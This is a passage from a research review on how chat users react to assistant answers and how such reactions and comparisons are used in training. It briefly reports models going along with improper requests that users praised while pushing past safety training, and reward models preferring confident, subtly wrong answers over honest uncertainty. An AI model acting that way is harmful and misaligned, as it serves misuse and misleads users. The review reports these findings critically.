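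| Positive feedback | Thanks or praises the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The boundaries between these types are blurry. The message about the y-axis asks for something that was missing, but one could also read it as a correction. When a second person labelled 68 of the conversations, the two labellers agreed reasonably well on whether a message was feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both considered a message feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time.

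Liu and colleagues used the same types but labelled every user message after the first, in 109 conversations. In about half of the conversations, two researchers labelled the same messages. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact type. People can therefore recognize feedback fairly consistently, though they often disagree about its type.

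Feedback was common in these conversations. In the 34 from WildChat, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the numbers were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Feedback is overrepresented in the LMSYS conversations because Liu and colleagues reused ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found it. The WildChat conversations were a small random sample, and a few long ones could account for many of the later messages.

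*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages on a much larger scale. The middle column below shows the paper's results, and the last column shows them recalculated as shares of follow-up messages only.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-up messages |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% | – |
| New request | 40.40% | 55.4% |
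| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 36.4% |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 6.5% |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | 1.7% |

After the fifth turn, 83.15% of user messages were re-attempts with feedback. Users who have what they need can leave, so the people still writing after five turns are disproportionately those who want something changed. The high percentage therefore doesn't mean that answers get worse as a conversation goes on.

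Re-attempts with feedback also averaged only 272 characters, compared with 725 for initial requests. A user who wants a change doesn't have to repeat what is already in the conversation. One WildChat user replied to an essay with "i said 2000 + word". Such a message is useful for training only if the developer keeps the original request and the essay with it.

The two studies of WildChat differ widely on how common feedback is. Liu and colleagues' hand labels found feedback in about 92% of follow-up messages, while the re-attempts and positive feedback in Jin and colleagues' data add up to only 45%. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the hand-labelled sample is so small. The definitions also differ. A request for more information can count as negative feedback in one scheme, on the grounds that the first answer should have included it, and as a new request in the other. Any estimate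 of how common feedback is therefore depends heavily on how the researchers separate feedback from new requests.

### How well models label reactions

Large studies use language models to find feedback because there are too many conversations for people to read. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the user's first request and the message to classify, without the assistant's answers. They don't report checking its labels against human labels. With so little context, a classifier can tell whether the user is still on the same task, but often can't tell whether the user is unhappy with the answer.

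In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user who is inventing a fictional world asks what it means to wear a hood there, gets an answer, and then asks how different social classes see the custom. GPT-4o labelled the second question as a re-attempt with feedback, but it could just as well come from someone who liked the answer and wanted to know more.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the whole conversation to Mixtral, an open model, and asked it to pick out the words that contained feedback. In the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found 134 cases, of which 58 matched one of the 101 human labels. Precision, the share of its finds that were correct, was 43%, and recall, the share of the human-labelled cases it found, was 58%. When the type of feedback also had to be right, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. Some of the errors were debatable, and Mixtral never confused positive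 feedback with negative.

The detailed categories helped. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral to find any sign of satisfaction and rate it from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched a human label. It often marked the user's original request, which can't be a reaction because it comes before the answer.

The method with categories extracted 173,859 cases of feedback from 115,312 conversations when run on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Those conversations make up 34.5% of the ones long enough to contain feedback, the same share as in the hand-labelled sample. This match is only weak evidence that the method is accurate, because false alarms and missed cases can cancel out in a total. If precision was the same as in the test, only about 75,000 of the extracted cases would match a human label.

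Liu and colleagues found automatic labelling even harder when a model had to label every message in a conversation. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether a message contained feedback only 41.6% of the time. Labelling every message as feedback would have scored higher, because most of them contained some. The model scored 49.0% when choosing among all six labels, which should be harder, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, its recall was 36%, so it missed nearly two thirds of the feedback.

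These error rates matter more for training than for counting. Researchers can correct a count if they know how often the labels are wrong, but a model trained on a reaction mislabeled as a complaint learns to avoid an answer the user may have liked. Experiments that train on extracted feedback have had mixed results, and noisy labels are one plausible reason.

### Who clarifies, and what early trouble predicts

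Reactions also show how much of the work of reaching an understanding the user does. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used Clark and Schaefer's theory to define labels for grounding acts, the moves people make to check, show or restore understanding. They applied the labels to 55,344 conversations from WildChat and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

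GPT-4o-mini did the labelling here too. On 108 messages that three of the researchers had labelled, it scored 0.75 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. This is much better than it did on Liu and colleagues' feedback types, but the test was small, with only four acknowledgements and seven clarifications.

Users of the two chat assistants restated or corrected their requests in about 23% of their messages, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. They clarified something in 6% of messages, compared with 2% for the assistants. They also asked 15.6 times as many questions that built on the last message as the assistants did, while the ratio in MultiWOZ was 1.7.

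The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so the models did not clarify less often than people in the same role. The people may have needed to clarify less because their users had narrower tasks. A larger difference was that the models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that models cover several possible meanings of a request at once instead of asking which one the user intended.

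Their study also has the best evidence on how whole conversations go. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message restated or corrected something was 12% at the first opportunity, and 30% for the next message if the first had done so. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8% to 32%. Signs of progress were also more likely after an earlier one, rising from 32% to 47% in WildChat and from 23% to 44% in Bing Chat.

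Shaikh and colleagues describe these failures as compounding, much as errors accumulate in imitation learning. But the same numbers could arise if early failures had no effect on later turns. Suppose that 40% of conversations involve a hard request, and every turn in them has a 30% chance of going wrong regardless of what happened before. In the other 60%, nothing goes wrong. The failure rate at the first opportunity is then $0.4 \times 0.3 = 12\%$. Any conversation with an early failure must be a hard one, so its next turn goes wrong 30% of the time. Both rates match the WildChat figures exactly. An early correction is a useful warning sign either way, but the logs aren't enough to tell whether a better first answer would have prevented the later failures.

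A user's message alone weakly predicts how the user will react to the answer. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to predict the reaction from the message without seeing the answer. They left the users' messages unmasked. The trained model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4o-mini, given only a few examples, scored 0.51. The trained model did worst at predicting that a user would end the conversation.

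Shaikh and colleagues used this forecaster to select 1,740 WildChat requests for a benchmark called RIFTS. A model does well if it asks for clarification when users would otherwise have to correct or clarify something, asks a follow-up question when users would build on the answer, and simply answers the rest. Seven models from early 2025 or before averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when they only needed to answer, but about 2% of the time when they should have asked a question. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when the researchers used the forecaster to decide which requests should come with an instruction to ask a question.

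That improvement probably overstates how well the method works, because a forecaster of the same kind had chosen the test items. Also, a forecast that users will have to clarify something doesn't prove that asking them a question would have helped. One of the requests that supposedly need clarification is about what causes tailbone pain, and many people would be happy with a list of common causes.

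### When users don't react

All of these studies depend on what users write, and satisfied users have little reason to write anything. Jin and colleagues think positive feedback is rare because people often leave once they have what they want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that users can get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it. Their automatic method found about 15 times as much negative feedback as positive, but this ratio doesn't measure how often the models failed, because it includes only the feedback people chose to write.

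Dissatisfied users often stay silent too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with earlier annotations of 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' chatbot. Those conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 cases of feedback. Even if each case concerned a different error, users let at least 37 errors pass without comment. Petrak and colleagues have a category for users who ignore a mistake and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because recognizing it requires already knowing that the answer was wrong. Traum's objection applies here, since one can't tell from the text of a reply whether the user accepted an error or failed to notice it.

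A user's next conversation sometimes shows that the previous one failed. Shaikh and colleagues found that, among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with the user restating or correcting a request they had made in the previous 30 minutes. The earlier conversation might look successful on its own, because the user stopped writing without complaining. This check requires user identifiers, which only WildChat had, and it misses people who gave up or went to another service.

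Silence is weak evidence of whether an answer satisfied the user, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 70% of answers satisfy the user, and 80% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied ones leave without replying. Of those who leave silently, $0.56 / (0.56 + 0.15) \approx 79\%$ were satisfied. This is above the overall 70%, so silence is slight evidence of satisfaction. If the two leaving rates are swapped, the share is 59%, and silence is slight evidence of dissatisfaction. Developers can't tell from a log which case applies, so to learn from silence they need another source, such as a survey of people who left.

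### Whose reactions the logs contain

The people in these collections are not typical users. WildChat users agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, which may have kept them from discussing private matters. Many LMSYS-Chat-1M users were testing models rather than trying to get something done, and Liu and colleagues found more ill-defined tasks and edge cases there. When Jin and colleagues prepared WildChat for training, they removed users with more than 100 conversations because programs had often generated those messages. Still, the figures from Bing Chat, a commercial service with millions of users, suggest that some patterns also occur outside free research chatbots.

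The assistants in these logs are also older than current ones. Liu and colleagues studied LMSYS conversations that were mostly with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and WildChat conversations with 2023 versions of GPT. Better models may leave users with less to correct, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect more feedback as conversations become more natural. As evidence, they note that feedback was much rarer in the conversations with the 2019 chatbot than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two collections also differ in their users and purposes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to better models.

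Averages over users can hide differences that matter for training. Jin and colleagues analysed preferences inferred from the messages of 5,000 WildChat users. About half wanted long, informative answers, and 36% wanted concise ones. About 60% wanted expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. As in the cover letter example, a model that learned only the majority's preferences would serve a large minority badly. Logs that link each person's conversations could help a model tell these groups apart, though many users give too little feedback to reveal a preference.

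Some users also praise answers that a developer would not want to encourage. In each of the two collections, Liu and colleagues scored the toxicity of 1,000 user messages that led to positive feedback, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 random ones. In both, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of them and found users praising models for going along with improper requests. In many of the LMSYS cases, users were trying to get around a model's safety training and praised the model to encourage it to go further.

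The pattern was different in WildChat, where the requests that led to praise were on average the clearest and most demanding, so much of that praise was probably for good work. Refusals made up under 3% of answers in either collection, too few to explain most complaints. But rewarding every answer that got a "thank you" would also reward answers to harmful requests, and the only way to exclude those is to look at what the user asked for.

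## Tests of models trained on example answers

Critics of instruction-response pairs often don't separate the training method from the data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may be a poor way to learn conversation whatever the examples contain, or it may work well once the examples continue past the first answer. The simplest way to find out is to keep using SFT and change only the examples.

### Adding thirty conversations

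In *LIMA*, an early test of this kind, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 instruction-response pairs. Three quarters of the pairs came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves. They used no preference comparisons. The resulting model, also called LIMA, answered single requests well. People judged its answers to be as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases.

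The researchers then held ten live conversations with LIMA and marked each response as a fail, a pass or excellent. LIMA often referred back to earlier messages, although none of its fine-tuning examples did this. But in six of the conversations, within three exchanges it had failed to do what the user asked. In one of them, the user asked LIMA where it would go in a time machine, then asked it to turn the answer into a fictional essay. LIMA repeated most of its first answer and added a paragraph about the machine being unreliable. When the user complained that the essay didn't describe the Moon landing, LIMA did better and wrote the missing scene.

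Next, the researchers collected 30 conversations, ten of their own and 20 based on comment threads from Stack Exchange. They went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts. Failures fell from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

Ten conversations is a very small sample, and responses within a conversation depend on each other, so it is safer to count conversations than responses. Zhou and colleagues judged the new model significantly better in seven conversations and tied in the other three. If the extra examples had made no difference, and each of those seven conversations had been equally likely to favour either model, the chance of all seven favouring the new one would be $1/2^7$, or less than 1%. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.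 Even if the 46 responses were independent, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. The tests also differed between the two models, because in a live conversation the person's messages depend on what the model has just written.

Both runs used the same base model and training method, so LIMA's early failures weren't an unavoidable result of SFT. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model conversation from nothing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the base model had already learned to converse in pretraining and that fine-tuning only brought this ability out. This fits with the fact that base models were trained on many forum threads in which people answer back. The experiment doesn't show why the 30 conversations helped. They may have shown the model how to deal with a dissatisfied user, or just that a conversation can have more than one request.

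### Training on complaints

An older experiment, reported in *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021), focused on complaints. It used chatbots that had learned from online discussions and often reacted badly to criticism. When someone objected to a remark that women belong in the kitchen, one of them, DialoGPT, replied, "It's not sexist if it's true."

The researchers took conversation excerpts that ended in an offensive message. Paid workers wrote a complaint about the message, and other workers wrote a polite reply that acknowledged the complaint. After checks, the dataset contained 7,881 of these dialogues. The researchers fine-tuned two chatbots on a mix of these dialogues and ordinary small talk, so that the chatbots could still hold a normal conversation.

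The larger chatbot apologized in about 19% of its replies to complaints before this training and about 90% afterwards. When raters chose which version's reply was more likely to lead to a civil conversation, they picked the trained version 83% of the time. The two versions did not differ significantly in how engaging raters found them in ordinary conversation.

As a control for the smaller chatbot, DialoGPT, the researchers fine-tuned a copy on polite small talk without any complaints. Raters preferred the version trained on complaints in 86% of comparisons with this copy. Both versions had gone through SFT on well-behaved conversations, so the complaints and the replies to them account for most of the difference.

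The chatbots learned fairly crude reactions. Five stock apologies made up 85% of the larger chatbot's replies to complaints. It also apologized when nobody had criticized it. In one conversation, it mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920, the user replied "Oh that's so sexist!", and the chatbot apologized.

An earlier version was trained on small talk that came with short descriptions of each speaker's personality, and on complaint dialogues that had none. In conversations without descriptions, a quarter of its ordinary replies contained "sorry", and only 40% of those were appropriate. It had apparently learned to treat a missing description as a sign that an apology was due. Developers who add real reactions to their training data could have the same problem if the new conversations differ from the old ones in some irrelevant way.

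The chatbot's most common apology included a promise to reflect on what the user had said. But as Ung and colleagues point out, nothing in the model changes after the apology, and it would make the same offensive remark again. In the notation of the plot example, the training improves $y_2$, the answer after the complaint, and leaves $y_1$ unchanged. The study also relied on raters' guesses about which reply would keep the conversation civil, and did not measure how people who had been offended reacted to the apologies.

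### More turns without reactions

Conversations can help a model in ways unrelated to complaints. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built a test that measures the effect of extra turns alone. They put each request from AlpacaEval, a standard set of single requests, at the end of a conversation with up to eight user messages. The earlier messages ask about related topics, but the last request makes sense without them, so a model could give the same answer with or without the conversation.

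GPT-4.1 then judges the model's answer at the end of the conversation against the same model's answer to the request alone. If a model does equally well in both settings, its conversation answer should win about half of these comparisons. The conversation answer won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 38.9% for the open model Olmo 3 7B. Qwen 3 8B, another open model, did slightly better in conversation, with 53.2%.

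Part of this gap may come from the judging. Models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, and this version of the test doesn't correct for length. A model that explained something earlier in the conversation may reasonably keep its last answer short and lose the comparison as a result.

The researchers also tested whether training could close the gap. They started with a version of Olmo 3 7B that had already been trained with SFT on mostly single-turn data. They then either continued SFT with synthetic conversations or added synthetic conversations to the comparisons used for DPO. The table shows the results in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

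| Training | Wins against its own single-turn answers | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Further SFT on 10,000 conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO with single-turn comparisons only | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO with 10,000 conversations added | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO with 20,000 conversations added | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Further SFT brought the largest gain but made the model worse at following instructions and recalling facts. DPO brought most of that gain without making the model worse at either. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more than DPO on the quality of the model that wrote the example answers. Neither method simply made the model better at answering everything. After further SFT, the model's win rate against GPT-4's single-turn answers rose from 10.0% to 24.1% in conversations, but only from 23.9% to 25.1% on single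 requests.

Most of these synthetic conversations contain no reactions, because GPT-4.1 wrote the user's messages from the final request without seeing any of the answers. Some messages rephrase the request, as a dissatisfied user might, but the answer before them could have been good. The researchers also tried a mixture in which, in some conversations, a model played a user who responds to the answers, for example by asking for clarification. With the same total of 10,000 conversations, the mixture did slightly worse in SFT, at 41.9%.

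The test contains no complaints or corrections, so a model that had learned to handle them would do no better on it. Reactions may therefore still be useful as training data. The experiment does show that a model trained mostly on single requests gets worse as a conversation goes on, even if the user never responds to anything it writes. LIMA's 30 conversations may have helped largely by fixing this simpler problem.

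### Requests that arrive in pieces

In real conversations, later messages often change what the user is asking for. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting complete requests across several messages. In one example, a school maths problem, Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the remaining facts in later messages, at most one at a time.

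The researchers used 600 requests from six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. They ran each request ten times with each of 15 models, in three ways: as the original request, in pieces over several turns, and with all the pieces listed in a single message. When the request came over several turns, GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

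Scores were 39% lower on average when the request came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths problems. With all the pieces in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording of the request explains little of the drop.

To see what went wrong, Laban and colleagues compared scores across the ten runs of each task. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly a model's best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that solves a problem in five of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. When requests arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled, which means the models could still do most of the tasks, but not dependably.

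The transcripts suggest that this happens because models tend to offer a full solution before they have the information they need, fill the gaps with guesses, and then keep the earlier attempt when new facts contradict it. Longer answers contained more guesses, which the researchers think make it harder for the model to separate the user's requirements from its own earlier text. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own random choice as evidence, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

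Several simple remedies helped only partly. When the simulated user repeated every fact in one final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still well below its 93% on complete requests. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, did little. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points on complete requests but still about 30 on requests split across messages.

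Extra turns did not lower scores in a smaller test, in which two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each new sentence only adds to a translation, but a new fact about the snowballs changes the whole solution. So models seem to struggle with revising an answer, which is also what users ask for when they complain.

The simulated users never complained. They supplied the next fact whether the last answer was right or wrong. Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations are harder, because real users may leave out information or give up. That is plausible, but real users can also say that an answer is wrong and explain why, which might help a model stop relying on it. The test doesn't show which effect is stronger.

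The results also don't isolate the effect of SFT, because all 15 models were finished chat models and most had gone through some form of reinforcement learning. The two trained to reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Any reactions the developers had used in training were not enough to prevent the problem. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so the size of the drop may differ today.

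Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation more than the finding. They argue that models get lost because they misjudge what the user means, not because they lack ability, and they report a method that considerably reduces the performance drop in several models. Their explanation is consistent with the original data, in which aptitude fell much less than reliability. If they are right, a model could improve a good deal by learning how people tend to reveal what they want, and logs of real conversations contain many examples.

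### Writing the user's next message

None of these tests asks whether a model can anticipate a reaction. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, test this by having the model write one. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives a request, $o_0$, and writes an answer, $y_1$.
2. The researchers add the answer to the conversation, followed by the marker that opens a user's turn, where a chat program would wait for the person to type.
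3. The same model continues the text. It gets no instruction to imitate a user.
4. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads all three messages and decides whether the last one is a genuine follow-up, meaning that it refers to, reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation.

The main measure is the percentage of genuine follow-ups. The model fails if it repeats the request, continues writing as the assistant, or sets an unrelated task.

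The researchers tested eight versions of Qwen3.5, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7, all of which are open models. The requests came from existing benchmarks with answers that a program can check, so the researchers could use the same run to measure how well each model solved the task. The table shows four of the Qwen3.5 versions. GSM8K contains school maths problems, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and IFBench contains requests with precise instructions. Each pair of numbers shows the percentage of genuine follow-ups at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1, where it picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

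| Parameters | Correct answers, GSM8K | Follow-ups, GSM8K | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0 / 13.7 | 0.5 / 16.2 | 3.0 / 27.7 |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5 / 7.7 | 13.1 / 19.7 | 2.0 / 36.0 |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0 / 22.0 | 1.5 / 35.9 | 1.0 / 30.7 |
| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8 / 18.0 | 0.5 / 12.1 | 9.7 / 43.7 |

Larger models solved far more maths problems, but they weren't consistently better at writing the user's next message. At temperature 0, Qwen models usually copied the original request. For example, the 27-billion-parameter version correctly answered a question about arm-wrestling matches, then repeated the question word for word. The gpt-oss models mostly repeated or checked the assistant's answer in the user's turn, and GLM-4.7 often wrote a plan for answering the request.

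The higher rates at temperature 1 show that many of these models assign some probability to a sensible reaction. As a simplified example, suppose a model assigns 80% probability to repeating the request and 20% to reacting. It would react one time in five at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it would always repeat the request and score zero. The low scores at temperature 0 therefore show only that a reaction isn't the model's most likely output, not that the model can't produce one.

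Changing the answer had a similar effect. When the researchers cut off the last part of the answer, GLM-4.7's rate of genuine follow-ups on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55%, often because it asked for the rest. Adding a question such as "What do you think?" to the answers raised the larger gpt-oss model's rate on IFBench from 1.3% to 25.7%. When a poem about eucalyptus trees ended with such a question, GLM-4.7, writing as the user, replied that the poem was great but that it had asked for at least 350 words. This is much like the complaint about the y-axis, though GLM-4.7 rarely wrote such complaints unprompted. Both changes had far less effect on the Qwen models.

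### What changes the score in training

All 11 models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested had already been through post-training, and the researchers don't know what data the developers used. They didn't run the test after each stage of training, which could show whether SFT on pairs weakens an ability that pretraining had created. But they did further train the two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on about 5,000 examples of conversations about hard maths problems. They trained one copy with SFT, masking the user's turns, and another with reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that led to better simulated conversations.

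| Version | Correct answers, GSM8K | Follow-ups, IFBench | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups, HealthBench | Follow-ups, Coval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% | 19.4% |
| After SFT | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% | 29.0% |

SFT raised follow-ups on IFBench from 1% to 48%, which is surprising because the masked loss didn't reward the model for writing user messages. The increase may have come from the trained model writing different answers, perhaps ones that invite a reply. But this can't explain the gains on HealthBench and Coval, where the model continues recorded conversations that already contain an answer. Another possibility is that the training disrupted the model's tendency to copy the request, along with much else, since its maths score fell by over 20 points.

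The experiment used one small model, so it is only weak evidence that SFT on conversations can make a model better at writing reactions without training it on reactions. It doesn't show that SFT improves conversational behaviour in general. For example, Shaikh and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that SFT didn't change how closely models agreed with people on when to use grounding acts.

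A low score on GSM8K is weak evidence of a problem, because people often don't react to an answer in the way the judge requires. In Jin and colleagues' data from WildChat, about 55% of follow-up messages were new requests. If many of those had nothing to do with the previous answer, a model that imitated users perfectly would fail the test much of the time. A user who gets a correct maths answer may also just leave, and a model can't write that as a message. Copying the request word for word is stronger evidence of a problem, because satisfied users rarely do it.

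A failure is also weak evidence about what the model can use when it answers. If its developers masked the user's turns, post-training never directly taught it what to write there, and if they trained it mostly on single requests, the text after a user marker was nearly always a new task. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that these effects of training could explain low scores, and note that they measure what a model writes, not what it represents internally. They suggest that this default behaviour is one reason assistants make poor simulated users.

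Passing is also limited evidence, because a plausible follow-up need not be what the actual user would have written, and a model that can write one doesn't necessarily take it into account when it answers. The judge is sometimes too lenient. It accepted a gpt-oss message as genuine even though the message worked through whether a molecule was chiral, which reads like the assistant's private reasoning. In blind checks, the judge agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of cases (kappa 0.73). But one gpt-oss model's score on Coval fell from 43% to 16% when the researchers replaced a smaller judge with this one. Large differences within a family of models are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

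### Including the user's words in the loss

If masking is part of the reason that models write poor user turns, an obvious remedy is to remove the mask. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested something close to this. For an instruction-response pair, their loss adds the request to the usual target:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid o_0) - \log p_\theta(o_0)$$

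The first term is ordinary SFT. The second trains the model to predict the request as well, except for the markers that the chat template adds.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven fairly small datasets, with and without the extra term. The average score on 18 standard language tests was 0.5 to 2.5 points higher with the term for all seven datasets. Results on open-ended requests varied more. On an early version of AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% for one dataset but barely changed for LIMA. On MT-Bench, which includes a follow-up question, scores rose for five datasets and fell for two.

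Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. When they trained on the LIMA data, having the model predict the requests as well raised the average loss on the training answers from 1.37 to 1.45 but lowered it from 1.32 to 1.17 on answers from another dataset. The method helped most when there were few examples, or when requests were long and answers short. In those cases the answers alone give the model little text to learn from, and predicting the requests keeps it from fitting the answers too closely. The researchers recommend dropping the mask only in such cases.

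This explanation doesn't involve people's reactions. Learning to predict requests teaches the model what people ask for, and an instruction-response pair contains no reaction to predict. The benefit Shi and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that training on complaints and thank-yous would help.

Developers can also give the user's tokens partial weight in training. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats the weights on prompt and response tokens as separate settings and compares 525 models trained with different combinations. To isolate the effect of reactions in the same way, a developer could train several models on the same logged conversations and vary only the weight on the user's follow-up messages. If the models with a higher weight then wrote better first answers to new requests, and not just more convincing user messages, learning to predict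 reactions would have improved the assistant.

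## Experiments with annotators' comparisons of answers

Developers usually follow SFT with training on preference comparisons. Annotators react to what the model wrote, so their comparisons could supply some of the information about people's reactions that example answers lack. But the annotator often isn't the person who needed the answer, and usually chooses before anyone has replied to it.

### What comparisons add to example answers

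In the best-known early example, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and later ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers contains $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ comparisons. Most of the answers came from models that had been through SFT, so the contractors were judging the kind of mistakes the model made.

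The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model it started from, 85% of the time. They preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results combine the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT alone improved on the prompted GPT-3, and training on comparisons improved the answers further. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

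Most of the requests came from customers of OpenAI's API, so the contractors were judging answers to other people's questions. Contractors agreed with each other on the better answer about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, but some probably comes from having to guess what the customer wanted.

### Choosing between answers in a live conversation

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected comparisons in a way that partly avoids this problem. At Anthropic, they paid workers to chat with a model about any text-based task the workers liked. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers collected 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, typically about four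 per conversation. For a separate dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of each pair.

Here the annotator is the person in the conversation. If she asks for a missing label, her complaint becomes part of the context for the next comparison, and she knows better than anyone whether the new answer deals with it. But she chooses before she replies, and nobody replies to the answer she rejected. If one of the two answers is a clarifying question and she picks the other, the data don't show how the conversation would have gone after the question. If she invented the task for the job, she also has little reason to care whether the answer works.

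Workers' judgements were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons, and random guessing would give 50%. Workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, since the researchers didn't expect them to check facts in any depth. Still, training on these comparisons worked well without a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. Workers preferred the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

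The reward models trained on these choices sometimes favoured confident answers over honest ones. In one test, the user asked how American presidential elections work. The reward model strongly preferred a detailed explanation with subtle errors to an answer that admitted not knowing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar bias in every reward model it tested. The models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

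This bias depends partly on what annotators are told to do. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their contractors to reward humility, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. A clarifying question is also an admission that the model doesn't know something, so training on comparisons might make models less likely to ask one.

### Putting a model in the expert's place

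In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested whether training has this effect. They looked at 100 two-person conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In each conversation, one person acted as an expert.

Before each of the human expert's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist. They compared the message the model wrote with the expert's, then used the original conversation for the next turn, so the model and the expert always responded to the same messages.

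In one conversation, a person seeking support says that friends at work are upset about the person leaving for a new job. The human supporter asks whether the person is happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 expresses sympathy and starts to reassure the person.

GPT-4 labelled each message as one of three grounding acts or as none of them. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more, and an acknowledgement only shows understanding. GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' well, with an average score of 0.89 out of 1.

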